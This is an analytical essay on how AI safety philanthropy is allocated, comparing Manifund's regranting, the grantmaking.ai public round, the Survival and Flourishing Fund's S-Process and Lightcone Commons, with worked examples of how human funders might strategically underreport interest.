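Manifund can pay a grantee less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. Regrantors can also approach people who haven't applied. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker learned that Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask for money. Becker gave him $7,200, enough for five weeks of research. Long would otherwise have spent those weeks applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems and has since raised more than $2 million.

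Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS. In 2023 Hubinger and three other regrantors gave Hoogland's team $143,200, its first research funding. Hoogland told Richardson, who works for Manifund, that the grant let the team start months earlier and that the public endorsements probably helped it raise money later, including $500,000 from SFF. Richardson thought the team would probably have raised the later money anyway.

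Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Manifund treats the 2023 grants as a stake that would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting programme had cost. This method suits an investment fund, where one great success can pay for many failures, rather than a donor, who owns no share of a charity's later success. Coefficient Giving's grant shows that a large funder thought highly of the merged organisation, which is only indirect evidence of how much good it does. If Timaeus would have found other money within a few months, the regrants only got it funded those few months earlier.

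Manifund is less enthusiastic about grants to organisations that were already well known, reasoning that a group that has raised $1 million should be able to reach the large funders by itself. It preferred Hubinger's grants to his MATS mentees over his grant to MATS itself. It also counts $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, as one of its less exciting successes, because Apollo had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Manifund uses these judgments to raise money for the programme.

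### Where the 2025 money went

The 2025 cycle ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget on 146 grants. These projects received the most:

| Project | Total | Regrantors | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 | Neel Nanda, $200,000 |
| Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 | Joel Becker, $150,000 |
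| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | Alexandra Bates and Lauren Mangla, $50,000 each |
| Apart Research, which trains new safety researchers | $115,000 | 4 | Richard Ngo, $100,000 |
| A feature film about humans gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 | Gavin Leech, $97,000 |

The programme was for small, early projects, and three quarters of its grants were for $10,000 or less. But ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about 42 per cent of the money. Some small grants had nothing to do with AI safety, such as one of $5,000 to make more people eligible to donate organs.

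Manifund counts 13 regrantors for the cycle. Its list of grants names 14 people, but two gave only $100 each. Becker and Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, directed about 40 per cent of the total. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced aren't on the list. Dividing the pool among many people didn't spread the decisions very widely, because some had far larger budgets or used them far more.

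Funding Lightcone fit poorly with Manifund's preference for unknown projects, since Lightcone and LessWrong had received well over $1 million from SFF's rounds by 2021. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, though he acknowledged that he had meant to fund individual researchers. Mangla and another regrantor, Thomas Larsen, argued that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders.

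### Two budgets and one shared favourite

Suppose the two recommenders from the S-Process example become regrantors with $100,000 each. Both like project X, only regrantor 1 likes Y, only regrantor 2 likes Z, and their value curves are the same as before. In the table, whoever gives first ignores what the other might do later.

| How they give | X gets | Y gets | Z gets | Value to regrantor 1 | Value to regrantor 2 |
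|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time, without checking | $100,000 | $57,100 | $42,900 | 892 | 720 |
| Regrantor 1 first | $69,400 | $57,100 | $73,500 | 845 | 786 |
| Regrantor 2 first | $59,200 | $98,000 | $42,900 | 1,008 | 637 |
| Through the S-Process, honestly | $60,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 | 978 | 670 |

If the regrantors don't check, they give X so much that its last dollar is worth nothing to either of them. Both would be better off if each moved $10,000 from X to their other project. Checking prevents this, but it gives a large advantage to whoever gives last. Regrantor 1 ends up with 1,008 by giving last and 845 by giving first, so both regrantors again have a reason to wait. The S-Process limits this because its recommenders take turns, whereas a regrantor can wait for months. Waiting also makes regranting slower, and speed is supposed to be its main advantage.

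Overfunding has happened on a small scale. In 2024 Gavin Leech, who later became a regrantor, asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to write a survey of AI safety research. Nanda and Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, gave him $9,000, Open Philanthropy added $5,000, and other donors on the site gave $12,000. The total was $26,000, which was $9,000 more than his highest request. Leech never produced the polished report for policymakers that the higher figure was supposed to cover, and the surplus went towards the next year's survey. The donors had no procedure for deciding who should take their money back.

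### Comments in place of a formula

Regrantors can consult a public page for each project, which shows how much it has raised and why people gave. A later donor can then fill the remaining gap or move on. Larsen gave $10,000 to AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, and wrote that he might well give more later. Other regrantors could take this into account, although the comment was not binding. AI Digest eventually received $97,000 from four regrantors, most of it from Becker.

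Publishing the reasons for a grant can also make regrantors' judgments less independent. Hubinger's grant and endorsement persuaded Kidd and Rachel Weinberg to support Timaeus. If Hubinger had been wrong, they would probably have been wrong too, so outsiders shouldn't count support from all three as three separate assessments. Copying another regrantor is still reasonable when that person knows the applicant and the others don't.

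The list of grants also leaves out anyone who considered a project and declined. When a project has no other funding, a regrantor has to work out whether other funders missed it or rejected it for good reason. Nanda addressed this when he gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who blog about AI, explaining that it had been overlooked. A regrantor with fewer contacts might not be able to tell. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a worry here too. SFF's recommenders sometimes talked each other out of a grant in meetings, but regrantors don't have to attend any such meetings.

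If a project drops out before Manifund pays it, each regrantor who committed money to it can simply spend that money on something else. Regrantors can also lend money or invest it in companies, and Manifund's general policy is to return any repayment or proceeds to the regrantor's own account.

### Friends, colleagues and former grantees

The local knowledge that makes regranting attractive often comes from friendship or work, so conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. Hubinger knew Hoogland's abilities from mentoring him. In May 2026 Nanda gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", which, judging by its name, seems to come from his own group of trainees. Forbidding such grants would remove some of the best-informed ones.

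Regrantors can disclose their connections instead of recusing themselves. Larsen attached a conflict-of-interest note to his Lightcone grant, and Mangla told readers that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Readers can then give less weight to the praise, but the grant still goes ahead. SFF's stricter rule requires recusal.

Whoever selects the regrantors has more influence than any of them. In 2026, Manifund named 34 people it would like to give $50,000 each if it raised $2 million, though not all of them had agreed. Fifteen had already been regrantors, and another four had received early grants through Manifund. One of the fifteen, Weinberg, helped build Manifund and is married to its founder, Austin Chen, as Manifund discloses. Manifund defends choosing the same people again as a way to give more money to those whose earlier choices turned out well, much as a successful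 investor has more to invest next time.

The comparison with investors is weaker than it looks, because a market determines their returns, while Manifund itself decides which past grants were good. As evidence, it often cites the money a grantee later raised from large funders. A regrantor could meet that standard by predicting what Coefficient Giving will fund, which would defeat the aim of having independent judges. However, Manifund says that controversial views shouldn't disqualify anyone, and its list includes an organiser of protests against AI development. Donors who dislike the selection can nominate someone else.

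### Whether personal budgets scale

In its 2026 appeal, Manifund argues that regranting can grow faster than a foundation because a foundation has to hire, train and manage full-time staff, while an expert can take on a budget and keep their job. Manifund also thinks that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because most experts know of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 more.

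This is a better argument for adding regrantors than for enlarging their budgets, since a regrantor who has funded the few people they know well then has to evaluate strangers, as other funders do. To distribute $100 million in budgets of $200,000, Manifund would need 500 regrantors, many times Hazell's estimate of how many people make AI safety grants now. Many other experts could presumably learn to make grants, but somebody would have to choose them and notice if they did badly.

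Panels also need far less time per dollar than regrantors. If the 13 regrantors each spent five hours a month during the 2025 cycle, they directed about $2,000 per hour. If SFF's twelve recommenders each worked the nominal 30 hours in 2026, they directed roughly $175,000 per hour. The real gap is smaller, because SFF's recommenders work more than their nominal hours and small grants need more attention per dollar. Regranting therefore looks better suited to finding new projects than to funding large ones.

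Manifund has also invited people with at least $50,000 of their own to become regrantors, so it doesn't have to raise the money. Leo Gao tried a similar programme, offering $10,000 grants for unusual, ambitious ideas, and Manifund reported ten grants by the summer of 2026. Another regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads the Falcon Fund, which has $500,000 and aims to make decisions within a week. It had made five grants totalling $140,000 by late September. Manifund handled $7.05 million in donations across all its programmes between January and the start of November 2026.

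### The million-dollar public round

In the summer of 2026, Matt Brooks, Anton Makiievskyi and Melissa Samworth tried to open the process to more people. They had built grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects looking for money, and Makiievskyi paid for a $1 million round to test it. In *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, the organisers promised to publish every application, review and decision. They hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well.

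*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, published in late June, set out slightly less open rules. Applicants could keep sensitive details private, and reviewers could leave private comments that funders could ask to see. Individuals and projects could apply for $5,000 to $50,000, and the organisers aimed to decide by 28 July. The first reviewers were the Manifund regrantors Leech, Kidd and Abramovitch. The rules didn't explain how the organisers would combine the reviewers' opinions.

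The organisers also set aside $100,000 for the people who wrote the best comments on applications, to grant as they chose. Someone who knew nobody at Manifund could earn a budget by showing good judgment in public. But the prize also gave people a reason to write comments that would impress the organisers, who acknowledged that the platform might encourage gaming and popularity contests.

One commenter worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or familiar names, and suggested collecting their views privately before they read the discussion. The organisers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for this round. Another commenter had a full-time job and could use a grant only if it was large enough to let him quit. He proposed pledges that would take effect only if other donors promised enough to reach that amount. The organisers advised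 applicants like him to ask for the minimum they needed. They had no formal way to coordinate donors, but thought a single funder would usually pay for a good application, because good applicants were scarcer than money.

The results cast some doubt on that. According to Manifund, the round received 581 applications. The organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects shared the $1 million, an average of about $30,300 each. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing, although a reviewer may endorse a project without thinking it should be funded ahead of others. Manifund's summary doesn't name the 33 projects or explain how the organisers chose them. In a retrospective on 14 August, the organisers wrote that they had many ideas but needed time to settle their plans. By 1 November they had not announced a second round.

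## 2024–2026: The S-Process grows and opens to many funders

The grantmaking.ai round had enough money for only about a third of the projects its reviewers endorsed, while the much larger Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was running short of its judges' time. The totals in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* come to about $19 million for 2021, $42 million for 2023, $24 million for 2024 and $35 million for 2025. Since 2024 SFF has held one general round a year instead of two, so a panel has to consider a whole year's applicants at once.

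SFF also gave away more than its published estimate in every general round from late 2022 to 2025. In 2025, the total was $14 million above the top of the estimated range. Recommenders therefore have to draw curves that are good enough to guide much more money than they expect.

### Three panels instead of one

Twelve recommenders took part in 2024, twice as many as in 2021. Six formed the Main Track. Three formed the Freedom Track, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes as looking for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies. The other three formed the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to empower people who have little power. All twelve could fund any eligible application. Extra panels can reach applicants whom the first panel doesn't know, and so can address part of what worried Mowshowitz in 2021.

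The panels funded very different projects. These are five of the 80 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed in 2024. The "average judge" is the simulated recommender that SFF added that year.

| Project | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,508,000 | $42,000 | $0 | $71,000 |
| MATS | $639,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Global Shield, which works on policy for global catastrophes | $39,000 | $353,000 | $0 | $32,000 |
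| AI Objectives Institute | $0 | $0 | $419,000 | $119,000 |
| SaferAI | $23,000 | $0 | $0 | $72,000 |

Only three of the 80 projects got money from all three human panels, and 54 got money from just one. The Fairness Track overlapped least with the others. About 93 per cent of its $2.26 million went to nine projects that neither of the other panels funded. A panel that gave a project nothing may still have liked it. The Freedom Track, for example, may have thought that the Main Track was already giving MATS enough.

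In 2021, Mowshowitz had considered the AI Objectives Institute actively harmful. In 2024 he sat on the Freedom Track panel, which gave it nothing, but he could not reduce what the Fairness Track gave it.

The tracks mattered less in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the three Freedom Track recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $14 million, almost as much as the six on the Main Track. The Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. Projects that had applied only under the heading of freedom received just $1.1 million, so most of the Freedom Track's money went to other projects. Presumably Tallinn trusted the Freedom Track's recommenders more than the planned budgets implied.

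The amount recommended for an organisation can depend heavily on the panel. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, while the Main Track recommended $46,000. But some of that gap may exist because Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was on the Main Track and couldn't direct money to his own organisation.

### A judge made of averages

Turn-taking can leave a widely liked project short of money, and the simulated recommender addresses this weakness. In the earlier example, six recommenders with $100,000 each spent everything on six different favourites, and a seventh project that all of them liked got nothing. Suppose the funder takes $10,000 from each of them and gives the $60,000 to a simulated recommender that uses the average of their curves. On the averaged curves, the first dollar to the seventh project is worth 3, while the next dollar to any favourite is worth only about 0.7,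 because five of the six recommenders value it at zero. The simulated recommender puts the whole $60,000 into the seventh project, and all six recommenders are better off by their own estimates.

In 2024 the average judge spread $1.69 million over 43 projects, about $39,000 each. It mattered most for the three organisations that no human panel funded, and then for projects like SaferAI, which got three quarters of its money from the average judge. The average judge's budget grew to $3.58 million in 2025. That year it recommended $676,000 for FAR.AI, while the three human panels together recommended $243,000.

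Averaging makes the size of a recommender's numbers matter, a problem the rest of the S-Process avoids. Suppose one recommender values the next dollar to P at 10 and to Q at 5, while another values them at 4 and 8. P has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. If the second recommender multiplies everything by ten, Q has the higher average, 42.5 against 25. For 2024, SFF described an equally weighted average of the curves. For 2025, it described an average that gives each recommender equal influence, which should remove the advantage of writing bigger numbers. A recommender can still gain influence over the average by exaggerating the gap between a favourite and everything else, as in a points vote.

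The average judge can also fund a project that some recommenders consider harmful. Two recommenders publicly disendorsed the 2025 grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but the average judge still recommended $108,000 for it. The curves cannot go below zero, so the two objections could not lower Ovelle's average more than indifference would have.

### Small grants before the round

A round takes six to eight months, a long wait for a small organisation. SFF therefore lets Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, make *Speculation Grants* in advance. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval. SFF pays the difference if the panel later recommends more than the advance, and the recipient keeps the whole advance if the panel recommends less.

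In 2024, the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University received an advance of $480,000. The panels and the average judge then recommended $32,000, but the lab kept the other $448,000, so one or more Speculators had in effect overruled everyone else. That $448,000 was more than half of all the money that advances added to that year's recommendations. Advances totaled $4.8 million, about a quarter of the money SFF expected to distribute.

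The advances also largely determine which applications enter the round. An applicant who gets one is guaranteed consideration, and over 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. A recommender can bring in an application without one, but SFF says this is rare. The filter saves the recommenders a lot of reading, but it gives the Speculators power over which projects they see.

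The 2024 results suggest that this power matters. SFF's list shows no advance for nine of the 80 funded projects. Eight of those nine got money from the Fairness Track, and those eight received 83 per cent of the money that panel recommended. If an advance had been compulsory, the Fairness Track would have lost most of the projects it wanted. Its recommenders apparently knew of work that the Speculators had missed or didn't value.

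### Money that depends on other donors

In 2025 SFF started offering *matching pledges*. Tallinn promises a project up to a set amount but pays only as other donors give. At a rate of 1x he adds one dollar for each outside dollar, and at 3x he adds three. These pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million SFF recommended that year. MIRI, FAR.AI, Palisade Research and METR each received part of their funding as a cash advance and the rest as a pledge. To collect all of its $1,392,000 pledge, MIRI would have to raise the same amount from other donors at 1x, or $464,000 at 3x.

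SFF wants projects to depend less on a single funder, and a pledge can also end the waiting game. Suppose Alice promises to pay half of project X if Bob pays the other half, and nothing otherwise. If Bob accepts, he gets 3.5. If he refuses, X gets no money and he gets 1 from funding Z. Bob accepts if he believes Alice would let X fail, but he does better to refuse if he expects her to give in and pay for everything.

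The algorithm also boosted applicants who chose a pledge, to reflect the outside money the pledge would bring. Suppose a recommender values the next dollar to a project at 5. At a rate of 1x, each dollar from Tallinn brings another from outside donors, so a full boost would raise the value to 10. If half the outside money would have come anyway, the right figure is 7.5. An applicant with loyal donors could therefore get a better score for money it would have received anyway. A commenter on *Lightcone Commons*, who had been through SFF with a matching pledge, thought that much of the matched money would have been given without the match. He also noted that it would be odd for Tallinn's gifts through one channel to attract a match from Tallinn through another.

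About $30 million of the 2025 total went to AI, if the rough tally of 86 per cent is right. Some of the rest went to biosecurity, including $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA.

### The 2026 round and its tired judges

For 2026, SFF planned to give away $20 million to $40 million. It kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and a planned budget of $2 million to $4 million. Recommendations for these rounds were due by the end of November. The new rounds are mostly not about AI safety, although SFF is particularly interested in how AI affects climate and animals, and presents self-enhancement as a way for humans to keep pace with AI.

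SFF published main-round recommendations on 30 September. The $64 million that Manifund expects it to give in 2026 is far above the planned maximum.

Mowshowitz's account of the round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* is almost the reverse of his report on 2021. He had once doubted that any single judge could spend the whole budget well, but he would now have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more than was available. The constraint was now attention. Over 200 applications remained even after the advance grants had filtered out the others, and he found it impossible to keep that many in his head, even with extensive notes.

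He blamed part of this on the procedure, which made recommenders return to every application several times, often to little purpose, and work in small pieces spread over months. Even skimming each application for three minutes would take ten of the 30 hours that SFF expects from each recommender. He also found it hard to express many conflicting considerations in a single number for the value of the next dollar, and saw no obvious way to fix that. He thought better software and more human assistance would be easy improvements, and changes made during the round were already helping.

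Another critic, whom Mowshowitz calls Zack, wrote his own post about the process. Mowshowitz thought Zack's specific criticisms were valid but still took a positive view overall.

In the comments on his launch post, Habryka said he had heard from a recent recommender that SFF's AI tools imposed a rubric for evaluating applications. A commenter who appears to help run the rounds replied that the tool only suggested improvements to a recommender's notes, using a checklist of seven features that had made earlier notes useful. The commenter said this was one of five to ten uses of AI that year and that nobody had to follow the checklist, but could see how a busy recommender might have thought it was required.

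The shortage of time also hurt small donors. Mowshowitz had published a guide to promising non-profits after each of his two previous rounds and planned a third, but he explained in *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) that he had not had time to update it.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's new platform drops most of the requirements that Mowshowitz found tiring. Its judges, called evaluators, don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. Staff first screen the applications and rate them from one to five stars. Applicants don't need an advance grant, and matching pledges get no special treatment. Evaluators can also recommend projects that never applied. Habryka still expects evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 hours each round.

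He plans to hold a round every three months at first and hopes to hold them monthly from early 2027, which would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. He doesn't want the platform to run special tracks, but funders can attract applicants for their own causes. Ought already sponsors one such way to apply, the Epistemics Fund. Its applicants also enter the common round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

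Each funder and evaluator submits a *funding order*, which lists the best use of the first dollar and then the next-best uses until the money runs out. Funders can list evaluators as well as projects. For example, a funder might fund Alice's recommendations until those are only as good as Bob's, and then fund both.

When two funders want to support the same project, they split the amount they both want it to receive in proportion to their total budgets for the round. The funder who wants it to receive more pays the rest alone. Suppose one funder has a budget of $300,000 and wants the project to receive up to $100,000, while another has a budget of $100,000 and wants it to receive up to $150,000. The first funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second also pays the remaining $50,000, so each pays $75,000 in total, although the first has three times the budget.

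Suppose both funders rank project X first and want it to have $200,000. After that, funder 1 wants to give the rest of their money to Y, and funder 2 wants to give the rest of theirs to Z.

| What they enter | Paid to X by funder 1 | Paid to X by funder 2 | Y gets | Z gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $150,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Funder 2 claims to want only $100,000 for X | $175,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 | $75,000 |
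| Funder 2 leaves X out | $200,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Funder 1 leaves X out | $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Both leave X out | $0 | $0 | $300,000 | $100,000 |

Hiding an interest in X is safer for funder 2, the smaller funder, than for funder 1. Funder 2 can double Z's money this way without reducing X's funding. Funder 1 can double Y's money, but X's funding then falls by half because funder 2 can't afford to cover the rest.

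The fourth row also shows what happens to X and Z if funder 1 leaves the round. The software recalculates from funder 2's order and sends all of funder 2's money to X. Funder 2's second choice, which had seemed sure to receive $50,000, gets nothing.

### Whether a fairer split is harder to game

Proportional splitting changes how much each recommender pays toward a grant in the S-Process example of two recommenders with $100,000 each. Under turn-taking, X got $60,000, and recommender 2 paid $50,000 of it because recommender 1 had moved on to Y. If the platform's rule applies literally, the two recommenders split X's funding equally up to the point where recommender 1 would stop. Recommender 1 then pays $25,000 of X's grant instead of $10,000, and the totals are about $64,300 for X, $75,000 for Y and $60,700 for Z.

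| | Recommender 1's gain from hiding X | Recommender 2's gain from hiding X |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 3% | 10% |
| Splitting in proportion | 9% | 1% |

The fairer split mostly moves the temptation to pretend not to want X from recommender 2 to recommender 1, who used to spend little on X and now has more to save.

Lightcone Commons acknowledges the waiting game on its website, contrasting donors with investors, who want to be first because early money buys the most equity. It describes its rule as imperfect but "good enough" and very flexible. Mowshowitz says Habryka takes the same view, that people can play honestly and things will go well. Mowshowitz adds that anyone who gamed the system would be seen doing it, which would defeat the purpose.

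Some kinds of gaming would be visible because, by default, every funder and evaluator can see an evaluator's funding order. They would notice if someone praised X in a debate and then left it out, and funders could give that evaluator less money three months later. But the platform also lets evaluators ignore any application outside their interests, and Mowshowitz plans to do so. An evaluator who omits X to save money looks the same as one who never read about it. SFF required its judges to skim every application, which burdened honest judges but meant that none could claim not to have read about X.

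Even organisations that aren't gaming the process can cause trouble if they submit two plans that rule each other out. One funder may pay for the first and another for the second, since an order can't express "one of these but not both". Lightcone Commons' *Apply* asks applicants to make sure that all their applications could go ahead together.

### Looking first and paying later

Before committing any money, funders can read all the applications and nearly all the evaluations, and simulate where the money would go. They can leave if they don't like the result. This makes joining safe, but it also brings back the waiting game. If funder 2 sees that funder 1 will pay for X anyway, funder 2 can leave and give $100,000 directly to Z. The projects get the same amounts as if funder 2 had hidden an interest in X, and funder 2 avoids the platform's fees.

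Habryka's defence is that whenever one funder changes a budget or an order, all the others may respond, and the round ends only when everyone has approved their own final grants. Funder 1 can respond to funder 2's departure by giving X less. If the changes keep repeating in a cycle, Habryka will arrange a compromise or remove a funder, though he thinks this very unlikely. After approval, funders have two months to pay. The platform permanently bans any funder who doesn't, and tries to find the affected projects another funder.

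Tallinn added a safeguard of his own. He offered $10 million to the first round on condition that other funders also put in $10 million. These were the tentative amounts in July:

| Funder | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, with the condition |
| Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3 million and at least $2 million |
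| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $300,000 together |

The listed contributions, excluding Tallinn's, total roughly $14.3 million. If Moskovitz had left and nobody had given more, that total would have fallen to $9.3 million and Tallinn's condition would have failed, so about $15 million depended on Moskovitz's $5 million. The condition discourages large funders from leaving but not small ones, who can leave without bringing the total near the threshold.

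### Two per cent for the evaluator

Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3 per cent. Funders pay both fees on top of their grants, and Habryka lowers the fees for very large funders. An evaluator who directs $1 million gets $20,000, or about $250 to $330 an hour for the 60 to 80 hours a first round takes. An evaluator who directs $100,000 gets $2,000. Paying evaluators makes sense because Mowshowitz and others have long been short of time for this work.

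The fee doesn't depend on which projects an evaluator picks, so it gives no direct reason to hide an interest in X. It does reward evaluators for attracting funders, which they can do through good judgment, but also by writing persuasively or recommending what rich donors already like. Evaluators also earn nothing on unspent money, so they have a reason not to tell funders to save it for a later year, which SFF's recommenders could do with "hold". A flat payment per round would avoid both problems, but would pay a careless evaluator as much as a trusted one.

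Habryka has the most to gain when funders give money. He runs the organisation that collects the 3 per cent, serves as an evaluator, and selects every evaluator whom a funder doesn't bring. The seven he had confirmed in July included Soares, MIRI's president; Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder; and Caleb Parikh, who managed both of the funds on the list of funders. Funders who want more varied advice can bring their own evaluators, and they can see who recommended what before they pay.

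Nobody on the platform can block a grant that someone else wants to make. Habryka can refuse to send money through his own non-profit or company, but the funder can then pay the project directly. A project's critics can only try to change its supporters' minds. Because nobody has a veto, adding funders and evaluators makes the unilateralist's curse worse, as adding recommenders did at SFF.

### The first round

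The Long-Term Future Fund shut down in August, which changed the list of funders before applications closed on 23 August. By 14 November the platform had decided its first grants and posted a report on them. In July Habryka had expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The second round isn't due to finish until January 2027, so nearly all of the $45 million that Manifund lists for the platform in 2026 would have to come from the first round and direct grants. That would be close to twice the top of Habryka's range, though Manifund's figure may be only a guess.
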